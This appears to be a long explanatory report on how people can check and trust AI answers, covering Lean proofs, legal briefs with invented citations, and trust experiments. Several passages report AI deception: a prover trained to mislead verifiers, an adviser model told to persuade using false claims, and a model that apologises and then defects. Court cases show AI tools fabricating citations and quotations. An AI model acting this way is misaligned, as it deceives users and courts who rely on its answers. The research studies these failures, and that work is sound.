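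The number of attempts matters too. If the model correctly solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 1% of the rest, about 37 of its 387 apparent solutions would be wrong. If it wrote such proofs for 5% of the rest, about a third of its apparent solutions would be wrong. Lean would reject the wrong proofs however many problems the model had tried. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which might help outsiders estimate how often it writes convincing but wrong proofs.

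A missing formal proof is also a weak warning sign. Attempts to formalise a wrong theorem fail, so if OpenAI keeps trying to formalise its results, wrong ones should make up a growing share of those without a Lean proof. This resembles the market in which buyers grow suspicious of sellers who don't publish their scores. But Lean's libraries cover some fields of mathematics better than others, so a result may lack a formal proof because nobody has written the necessary definitions.

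Without a formal proof, readers usually rely on experts, but even experts struggled with some of the October manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When the article's writer asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one high-profile result, it called the result "a serious hallucination", but readers who can't check the manuscript can't check that verdict either.

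In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company said that at least five were probably correct, but experts had concluded that one it had been confident about was wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

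Human mathematicians also make mistakes. The startup Axiom Math says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. All were minor and correctable, which is some evidence that a literature can contain many errors and still reach the right conclusion.

### Training a model to write answers that others can check

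A proof-checking kernel cannot determine whether a tenant may leave her flat. Somebody could write her lease in a formal language and check the deduction, but a court might still have to decide whether an email counts as written notice. For questions like this, developers can try to make the AI's reasoning easier for a person or a weaker AI system to check. Citations also help, but less, because a reader must still find out whether the source exists and supports the answer.

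Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested a training method on grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A much stronger model, the prover, wrote the solutions in one of two roles, helpful or misleading. The prover was rewarded in both roles when the verifier accepted its solution, but the solution had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the misleading one. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions, including the wrong ones it had accepted, and repeated the process.

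Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to judge each solution also got better at checking the helpful prover's work, although training used only the small model as a reader. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge. However, training for solutions that were easy to check improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

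People got worse at spotting errors in the misleading prover's solutions. The same process therefore produces one model that is easier to check and another that is better at deceiving, and a user has to trust the provider to give her the one that is easier to check. A Lean proof doesn't require this trust, because the kernel checks every proof by the same rules, no matter who wrote it.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which goes further into advanced mathematics, Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to grade proofs written in ordinary language and list their faults. Another check tested whether those faults were real. They rewarded the proof-writing model for earning high grades and for assessing its own work accurately. They aimed to improve the proofs rather than make them easier for a hurried person to check.

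Both experiments were in mathematics, where the researchers had known answers or expert grades to train the verifier. For tenancy law, lawyers would have to grade the examples, and they would sometimes disagree. If they shared a mistaken reading of the law, the verifier would learn it, and training would reward the prover for repeating it clearly.

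## Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer who relies on an earlier court decision must state its name and where to find it, so anyone with access to a legal database can look it up in minutes. An invented decision is therefore much easier to catch than a mistake in a proof or in advice about a lease. Yet judges keep finding invented decisions in filings that people drafted with AI and did not check.

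The best-known early example comes from a New York personal injury claim against an airline. One of the claimant's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT, which he "falsely assumed was like a super search engine", according to *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, writes in the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* that the filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned them, Schwartz's side submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that such filings waste the court's time and the other side's time and money.

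### Three false quotations in one appeal

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a lawyer who had used an AI tool made for legal work. The lawyer, Steven Howe, represented John Farris at public expense. Farris had pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case and was appealing an increase in his sentencing level for having led others. Howe had a staff member upload the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool of the legal database Westlaw, to create a first draft of a brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and he used the same process for a second brief.

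The sources in the table are all real, but none of them contains the words that Howe's brief put in quotation marks.

| Source | What the brief claimed | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the sentencing guidelines | Being present or knowing about an offence does not make somebody a participant | No such sentence |
| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed an increase on similar facts | The court upheld the increase |
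| *United States v. Anthony* | The court cancelled an increase because nobody had shown that the defendant directed others | The court cancelled it over a question of counting, and the defendant admitted directing others |

The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They looked up the citations and could not find the quotations. In February 2026 they ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs and how he had checked them. Howe admitted that he had not adequately verified the drafts. He said he was unfamiliar with the program and had never been disciplined in his 40-year career.

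In April the court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. A new lawyer has to write new briefs, which delays the decision on Farris's sentence. Howe could have prevented this by reading the two decisions, which would have taken far less than the six hours he spent on the first draft.

### Who bears the loss

In the tenant's game, the person who relied on the answer also bore the loss if it was wrong. Here Howe relied on the answer, but Farris, who may not have known about CoCounsel, must wait longer for his appeal. The court also spent time investigating the briefs. CoCounsel's provider lost nothing in the case, because courts impose these sanctions on lawyers and parties, and it was neither. It might still lose customers or have to pay under the kind of liability rule discussed earlier.

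Farris was in his own trust game, with his lawyer, Howe, as the trustee. He depended on Howe to check the brief but could not see whether Howe did. Howe's conduct was therefore a hidden action, and the provider's may have been one too.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. If he had looked up ten of them at random, he would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one invented decision. He filed two more false citations after the court had begun to question the first ones. The judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost without a ruling on the merits, and the lawyer owes $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

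False citations do not always lose a case. Heather Hersh, a lawyer, asked a federal appeals court to cancel sanctions of about $33,000 against a colleague and their firm, in a brief that contained 16 invented quotations. The court cancelled the sanctions and a few weeks later fined her $2,500 for the brief (Elrod, 2026, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*).

Fines of this size give lawyers only a weak financial reason to check citations. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes $400 of a lawyer's time, an unchecked draft has a 10% chance of containing a false citation, and the court notices half of those. Skipping the check then costs her 5% of the fine on average, so the fine has to exceed $8,000 before checking saves her money. If each false citation the court notices also costs her client, the other side and the court $20,000 in total, her check would save them $1,000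 on average. That is more than the $400 the check costs her, but she still loses money by checking if the fine is below $8,000.

Actual fines seem to average much less than $8,000. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict that found just over $1.15 million in recorded monetary sanctions. It also reports 1,100 US cases for 2025 and the first half of 2026, which would mean roughly $1,000 per case. But lawyers can lose far more than the fine if a court refers them for discipline or clients stop hiring them.

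Sanctions on users could also lead providers to give fewer bad answers. In the tenant's game, the share of bad answers was k/6, the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents. If she had to pay a fine of 6 for every bad answer she acted on, that loss would rise to 12 and the share would fall to k/12. But this works only if the provider loses income when a user catches a bad answer. A lawyer with a monthly subscription pays the same however many false citations she finds.

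### What the growing count means

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It grew from 99 cases in May 2025 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*) to 2,334 in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

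More attention also raises the count. Readers send cases to Charlotin, and judges who have heard of *Mata* are more likely to look for invented decisions. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it should also have uncovered many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is weak, because a court has little reason to reread old briefs after a case ends.

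The database also misses many incidents. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) lists three likely reasons: nobody notices many of the errors, judges do not mention every error they notice, and most state trial court decisions are hard to find online. Totals also depend on what counts as a case. The British tracker described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October, but it includes suspected cases.

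The number of new cases is more informative than the cumulative total, which can only rise unless somebody removes cases. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. These figures suggest that invented citations may have started to decline soon after February, when the Fifth Circuit fined Hersh and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

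Part of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. The total includes 944 cases from before 2026, but the database listed only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin probably found most of the other 254 later. The figures for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

### Whether sanctions have changed checking

Even a real decline would not prove that lawyers check more. Suppose that people file 10,000 briefs drafted with AI, that 10% of the drafts contain a false citation, that users catch 60% of these before filing, and that courts report half of the rest. The database then gains 200 cases. Any of the following changes would halve that number:

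- AI tools improve, so that only 5% of drafts contain a false citation.
- Users catch 80% of the bad drafts instead of 60%.
- Courts report a quarter of the remaining cases instead of half, for example because the errors become harder to notice.

Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and some independent evidence supports him. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that was reported by *Nature* but not peer reviewed. Researchers gave 20 models prompts that had exposed faults in earlier ones, and the newest models rarely or never invented academic sources. The errors may also have become harder to notice because, as Elrod observes, they now often consist of false quotations from real cases or false claims about them.

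Sanctions, however large, can only deter lawyers who know that AI can invent cases. In February 2026, almost three years after *Mata*, a Louisiana lawyer told a court that he had not appreciated this risk, according to Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* (2026). Lawyers who do know may expect leniency. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) describes a case in which a New York judge found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented decision, but imposed no sanction.

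Judges seldom fine people who represent themselves, so if sanctions make lawyers more careful, we would expect lawyers' share of these cases to fall. In May 2025, slightly more than half of Charlotin's cases involved lawyers. In LawDistrict's later analysis of US cases, 60% came from people representing themselves. The difference could reflect sanctions, but more people without lawyers may also have started using AI, and Charlotin's figure includes other countries.

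Researchers could get better evidence by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after a court began imposing sanctions, and comparing the results with those from a similar court that imposed none. This would include errors that judges missed. To tell whether lawyers were checking more carefully or the tools had improved, researchers would also have to measure how often the tools available at each date invented citations. They could test the effect of sanctions more directly by giving lawyers AI drafts with planted errors, telling only some of them about recent sanctions, and counting how many errors each group finds.

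The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports on a similar audit of medical journals, in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four databases. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Most authors had faced no consequences from publishers, who had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. The audit ended in February 2026, before the decline in court cases began, so comparing the two can't show whether sanctions caused that decline.

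### What people say about checking and what they do

Surveys of how many lawyers use AI don't measure how many check its output. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students and graduates working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of court cases involving false citations fell while use grew this quickly, false citations per AI-assisted filing probably fell even faster, but that could be because the tools improved rather than because lawyers checked more.

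People's accounts of their checking are also unreliable when the truth could embarrass them. Hersh told the court that AI had only helped her organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, and she blamed the false quotations on summaries in public legal databases. The judges could not find the quotations on the sites she named and concluded that she had used AI to write much or all of the brief. They also concluded that she had not verified the brief's factual claims, because she did not explain how she had done so.

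The reasons lawyers give for not checking point to different remedies. Schwartz misunderstood what ChatGPT was, and training could have corrected that. Another lawyer, who used Claude to draft a motion in 2026, blamed "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). He needed a faster check or a later deadline. Both explanations come from lawyers apologising to a judge, and we hear nothing from those who skipped the check and were not caught.

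Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can observe whether participants check. Goeschl and Jarke found that participants checked less often when checking cost money. Doula and colleagues found that immediate feedback combined with a scoring rule made participants less likely to accept wrong AI recommendations blindly. Lawyers rarely get feedback this quickly. A lawyer whose unchecked brief happens to be accurate, or whose mistake nobody notices, may conclude that checking is a waste of time.

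Published papers are also evidence of what people do, but only where a check failed or never took place. *In Science Research, a Plague of Phony Citations Generated by AI* (Science and Culture, 2026) describes an estimate by Zhao and colleagues of 146,900 invented citations in papers on four research repositories in 2025. Many papers contained a few each, so the problem extended beyond a handful of careless authors. Even Topaz, who has studied AI for 15 years, missed a fake reference that an AI app added while he was using it to polish a paper. Several rounds of peer review also missed it before an editor caught it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

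Adding more people does not guarantee that anyone will check a filing, because each may assume that somebody else has. After ChatGPT invented citations in a Kansas patent case, five lawyers filed explanations in Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026). One said he had asked ChatGPT to help him find case law, but the court sanctioned four, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*.

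### Links to sources

A link next to each citation can let readers check it with one click instead of a database search. Some legal research tools also search a collection of real documents before they write an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes them less likely to cite a case that does not exist, but they can still misdescribe a real one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tools may have improved since, but the Sixth Circuit cited the same study in Howe's case when it warned lawyers not to rely blindly on products from trusted companies.

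How much a link helps depends on the type of error. LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors in court filings into three main types:

| Error | Share of errors | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Open the link or search for the case |
| The quotation is not in the case | 20% | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| The brief misrepresents a real case | 26% | Read the relevant part of the decision |

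A user who only confirms that each link opens a real case would miss nearly half of these errors. Suppose ten of a draft's 100 citations are false, and five of those ten link to real cases. If she used to check nothing, checking the links cuts the number of false citations she files from ten to five. But if she used to read every case and the links lead her to check only that they open, the number rises from zero to five.

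Links also help only if someone opens them. Hersh could have read many of the decisions in her brief for free on the legal sites she named. Software can avoid this problem by automatically looking up every case and searching it for the quoted words. The Free Law Project, which Hicks writes for, builds free tools for checking AI's work against court records, and Charlotin has developed his own checker. A perfect check of this kind would find the first two types of error in the table, which make up 73% of the total.

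The user still has to respond sensibly when a check finds errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found problems in a brief that Claude had drafted. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the clerk had caught invented quotations, and that the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

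## How trust falls and recovers after confident errors

The Louisiana lawyer kept relying on Claude after it made mistakes. In experiments, people who see a confident AI system fail usually become more cautious and can stay cautious long after the system returns to normal. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*.

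### Five wrong answers in a betting game

Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, then learned whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers, and the stated confidence was their main clue.

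In ordinary rounds, the system's confidence was a good clue to whether its answer was right. The system was right 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of answers correctly. A control group that saw only ordinary rounds judged 89% correctly and bet an average of 7 cents.

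A second group saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary rounds. They bet 5 cents on average. After the errors they earned 4.0 cents per round, compared with 5.2 in the control group. A third group saw five right answers with a confidence of only 10% to 40%. This lowered bets by less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per round.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

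| Confident errors | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 | Total earnings from round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

In the last 20 rounds, participants who had seen five errors judged answers almost as well as those who had seen none. They earned less in those rounds mainly because they bet less.

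Confident errors in one subject also lowered bets in the other. When only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions had such errors, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and 0.53 cents on the other. The game took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken these reactions.

### Whether slow recovery is irrational

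Suppose a user has counted 18 right answers in 20, a success rate of 90%, and then gets three wrong ones. Her count falls to 18 in 23, or 78%. She needs 27 right answers in a row to return to 90%, which is 45 in 50. More generally, after f failures, returning to a success rate r takes

f × r/(1 - r)

successes in a row. That is nine for each failure at 90% and 99 for each failure at 99%, so the better a system's record was, the longer a failure takes to make up for.

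A system that is still right 90% of the time has only about a 6% chance of giving 27 right answers in a row. If it continues at its usual rate, the share of right answers in the user's count will be about 85% after those 27 answers. We would therefore expect a user who simply counts to regain trust slowly, and doing so is not irrational.

But counting assumes that the system never changes. If the user thinks it may have broken, she should lose trust faster and also regain it faster. Suppose the working system is right 90% of the time, and she initially sees a 5% chance that an update has cut this to 30%. Three wrong answers in a row are 343 times as likely from the broken system as from the working one, so they raise the chance that it is broken to 95%. Her estimate of the chance that the next answer is right falls to 33%. Each right answer is three times as likely from the working system,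 so five in a row raise that estimate to 86%.

Participants in the betting game bet less than their success rate would explain. If they judged nine in ten ordinary rounds correctly and lost all five bets on the confident errors, their overall success rate by the last 20 rounds was about 80%, compared with 90% without errors. Reducing their bets in proportion would have taken them from 6.8 cents to about 6.0, but they bet 5.3. Giving more weight to recent rounds would have led them to bet more, because those rounds had gone well.

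Participants' caution also cost them money. At even odds, someone who thinks her judgement is more likely right than wrong earns the most on average by betting all 10 cents. Participants may have disliked risk or feared another run of errors, which no number of ordinary rounds could rule out.

Another reason for slow recovery may be that people take successes for granted. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) had 245 people guess whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. They fitted a statistical model in which each person's trust was low, medium or high. People with high trust were 15 percentage points less likely to keep it after accepting wrong advice than after accepting right advice. Right advice made people slightly more likely to move to higher trust, but only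 when they had rejected it. If this holds more widely, successes restore less trust among people who already follow the advice than one would expect from simply counting the successes.

### When users never learn the right answer

Dhuliawala and colleagues revealed the truth after every round, but chatbot users rarely get this feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared what happens with and without it. Students first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, a reliable adviser argued for the right answer and an unreliable one argued for the wrong answer.

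The table shows how often the adviser then persuaded students to change their answer to the fifth question. The first row combines two experiments, and the second row comes from a third experiment.

| Fifth question | Reliable, with feedback | Unreliable, with feedback | Reliable, no feedback | Unreliable, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
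| One the student had right and was sure of | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers did not make the adviser significantly less persuasive. With feedback, students learned to distrust the unreliable adviser, but it still persuaded 61% of them when they were unsure.

A confident error can do the most harm when the system has earned the user's trust. In the second row, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer to the fifth question. After seeing it give four right answers, two thirds of students gave up a correct answer, although students had been 95% sure of these answers on average.

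Trust also started high. In the first experiment, where students got feedback, they sided with the reliable adviser in 80% of disagreements on the first question and 95% by the fourth. For the unreliable adviser, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Jones and colleagues had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, so these rates may not apply to ordinary chatbots. No adviser improved after a bad start, so the experiments are evidence about how trust falls, not how it recovers.

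Even students who noticed that the adviser was often wrong could not tell why. Students who had the unreliable adviser and received feedback rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The tenant who gets a wrong answer cannot tell why it is wrong either.

Surveys also suggest that many users keep their trust after errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that false or invented answers had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those who lost a lot of trust had apparently not known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. Users who already expected mistakes had less reason to change their minds. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a language model and classed trust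 as stable for 76.5%, recovering for 5.3% and decreasing for 1%. Trust may have held partly because writing seldom has a right answer that could reveal a mistake.

### The distrust trap

A user who trusts a bad system may eventually notice its failures, but one who has stopped relying on a system sees no further outcomes, so she cannot learn that it has improved. Participants in the betting game saw whether every answer was right, even if they bet nothing on it, so trust may recover even more slowly outside the laboratory.

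Suppose the tenant knows that her chatbot used to answer half of tenancy questions correctly, and thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has raised this to 90%. Her q is 0.54, below her threshold of 0.6, so she doesn't use it. If the update did happen, she is giving up an average gain of 3 per question.

She can start by using the chatbot where mistakes do little harm, such as choosing restaurants, where her threshold is only 0.2, and watch how it does. But good restaurant tips are weak evidence that it will be right about tenancy law. A provider could also behave well until the stakes rise, like the trust exploiters in the simulations by Han and colleagues.

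She could instead ask tenancy questions whose answers she already knows, perhaps from an old dispute or an advice service's website, which takes only time. A right answer is 1.8 times as likely from the improved chatbot, so two in a row would raise her q to just above 0.6. The patient on warfarin, who needs a q above 0.9, would have to ask many more. If she thinks the chatbot is right about either 85% or 95% of drug combinations, and gives the higher figure a 25% chance, she would need ten right answers in a row to pass 0.9. One wrong answer would then return her q to about where it started. The chatbot may also have been trained on published answers, so it could do better on those questions than on new ones.

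Users can get stronger evidence by pooling their results. A user who checks 20 answers can measure a 90% success rate only to within about 13 percentage points, while 2,000 checked answers narrow this to a little over one point. A shared record, which the buyers in Erlei and Meub's market lacked, also helps people who have stopped using the system. But users may be more likely to report failures than successes, and if nobody has checked the answers, the record only measures user satisfaction.

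The user can also keep asking without acting on the answers, and see later whether they were right. The results of Li and colleagues suggest this could help, since correct advice raised trust when people had rejected it. This works for the tenant only if later events show whether the answer was right, which won't happen if she stays in her flat.

### Apologies, explanations and right answers

When a user points out a mistake, a chatbot usually apologises. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between apologies that only said "I'm sorry", explained the cause of the mistake, or expressed sympathy for the user. Participants preferred the explanation overall, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a citation. They were also less willing to trust the chatbot's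 next answer after that mistake than after a mix-up about time zones.

In about 12% of the cases where participants rejected an explanatory apology, they said it made excuses or shifted the blame. Participants were only imagining themselves as the user, and each apology came with a successful correction, so the study measures which apologies people like, not whether an apology makes them rely on the chatbot again.

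Research on robots suggests that words alone are unlikely to restore much trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. In one experiment with repeated failures, none of the four restored trust to its earlier level, although the robot may have failed again too soon for trust to recover. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and a robot loses more trust by breaking a promise than by failing after a simpler repair.

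A chatbot that will repeat a mistake can apologise for it as easily as one that won't. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives the example of a language model that apologises to another player, states that its reason is to repair trust, and then chooses to defect.

Explaining how a system works seems to help less than showing its results. Knowledge at Wharton describes two experiments by Ahn, Hosanagar and colleagues, in which 800 and 711 people predicted whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Seeing whether the AI's predictions came true affected participants' trust more than seeing how it made them. Some participants distrusted the AI after a single failure. Neither kind of information improved participants' own predictions by much, so restoring trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

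Giving accurate answers is the best-supported way to restore trust, but only if users can see that the answers are accurate. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the reliable adviser was 46 percentage points more persuasive than the unreliable one when participants received feedback, but had no advantage when they didn't. Even when accuracy is visible, trust recovers slowly after a run of errors. In the betting game, participants still bet about a fifth less than the control group after at least 25 ordinary rounds.

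### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

An assistant may be able to improve a user's decisions before her trust recovers. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from their symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

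High and low trust led to different mistakes. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the assistant adjust its advice to the user's trust. When trust was below 5, the assistant added an explanation that supported its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. In tests with a simulated assistant, the supporting explanations reduced wrongful rejections at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the reasons against the answer reduced wrongful acceptances at high trust by 10% to 23%.

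They then repeated the test on the science questions with a real language model, Meta's small LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. These figures cover only the cases where the user had first disagreed with the model:

| | Same advice throughout | Advice adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final decisions at low or high trust | 58% | 68% |

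The timing of the explanations mattered. Showing supporting explanations after every question reduced the doctors' accuracy, perhaps because users who already trusted the AI also found its wrong explanations convincing. Making users with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced how often they accepted wrong answers. Telling users with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not help, so they seem to have needed reasons rather than the appearance of effort.

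The method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the assistant, and most users do not rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason estimated trust from earlier interactions, but their best estimates correlated with the reported ratings at only about 0.5. Their participants also learned the right answer each time, so their trust partly reflected the assistant's real accuracy. The tenant's low trust may come from a single bad answer, or the assistant may not have given any bad answers.

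A provider that earns money when users rely on its answers has an incentive to show only supporting explanations and leave out opposing ones, and users would find the omission hard to notice. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using the method to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust.

### When the model behind the name changes

Evidence about a system's past answers helps users judge its next answer only if the system has not changed. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that infrastructure bugs had degraded some of Claude's responses over the previous weeks. The product name had stayed the same throughout, so users could not tell from it whether their earlier experience still applied.

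Suppose a bug of this kind caused the three wrong answers given to the user who had counted 18 right answers in 20. Once the provider fixes the bug, she can ignore those failures when judging the next answer. Her count is again 18 in 20, and she does not need 27 successes to restore it. But if the provider had replaced the model just before the failures, the 18 successes belong to the old model, and her count for the new one is 0 in 3. The same 23 answers justify high trust in the first case and very little in the second, and the provider is far more likely than she is to know which case applies.

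Different models can also answer under one name on the same day. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that a product may send different tasks to different specialised models, so a user who distrusts its trivia answers because it got mathematics questions wrong may be making a mistake.

Shared records have the same weakness, because a large record takes time to collect and by then may describe a model people can no longer use. OpenAI has already deprecated GPT-4.5, the adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. When a provider changes a model, it also has a reason to keep the old name if the name has a good record and to drop it if the record is bad.

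Users could judge much better which evidence of an AI's reliability still applies if providers published the date of every change that might affect answers, including temporary faults. A user who had saved a set of questions with known answers could then ask them again after each change, instead of waiting for a new mistake to show that something had changed.
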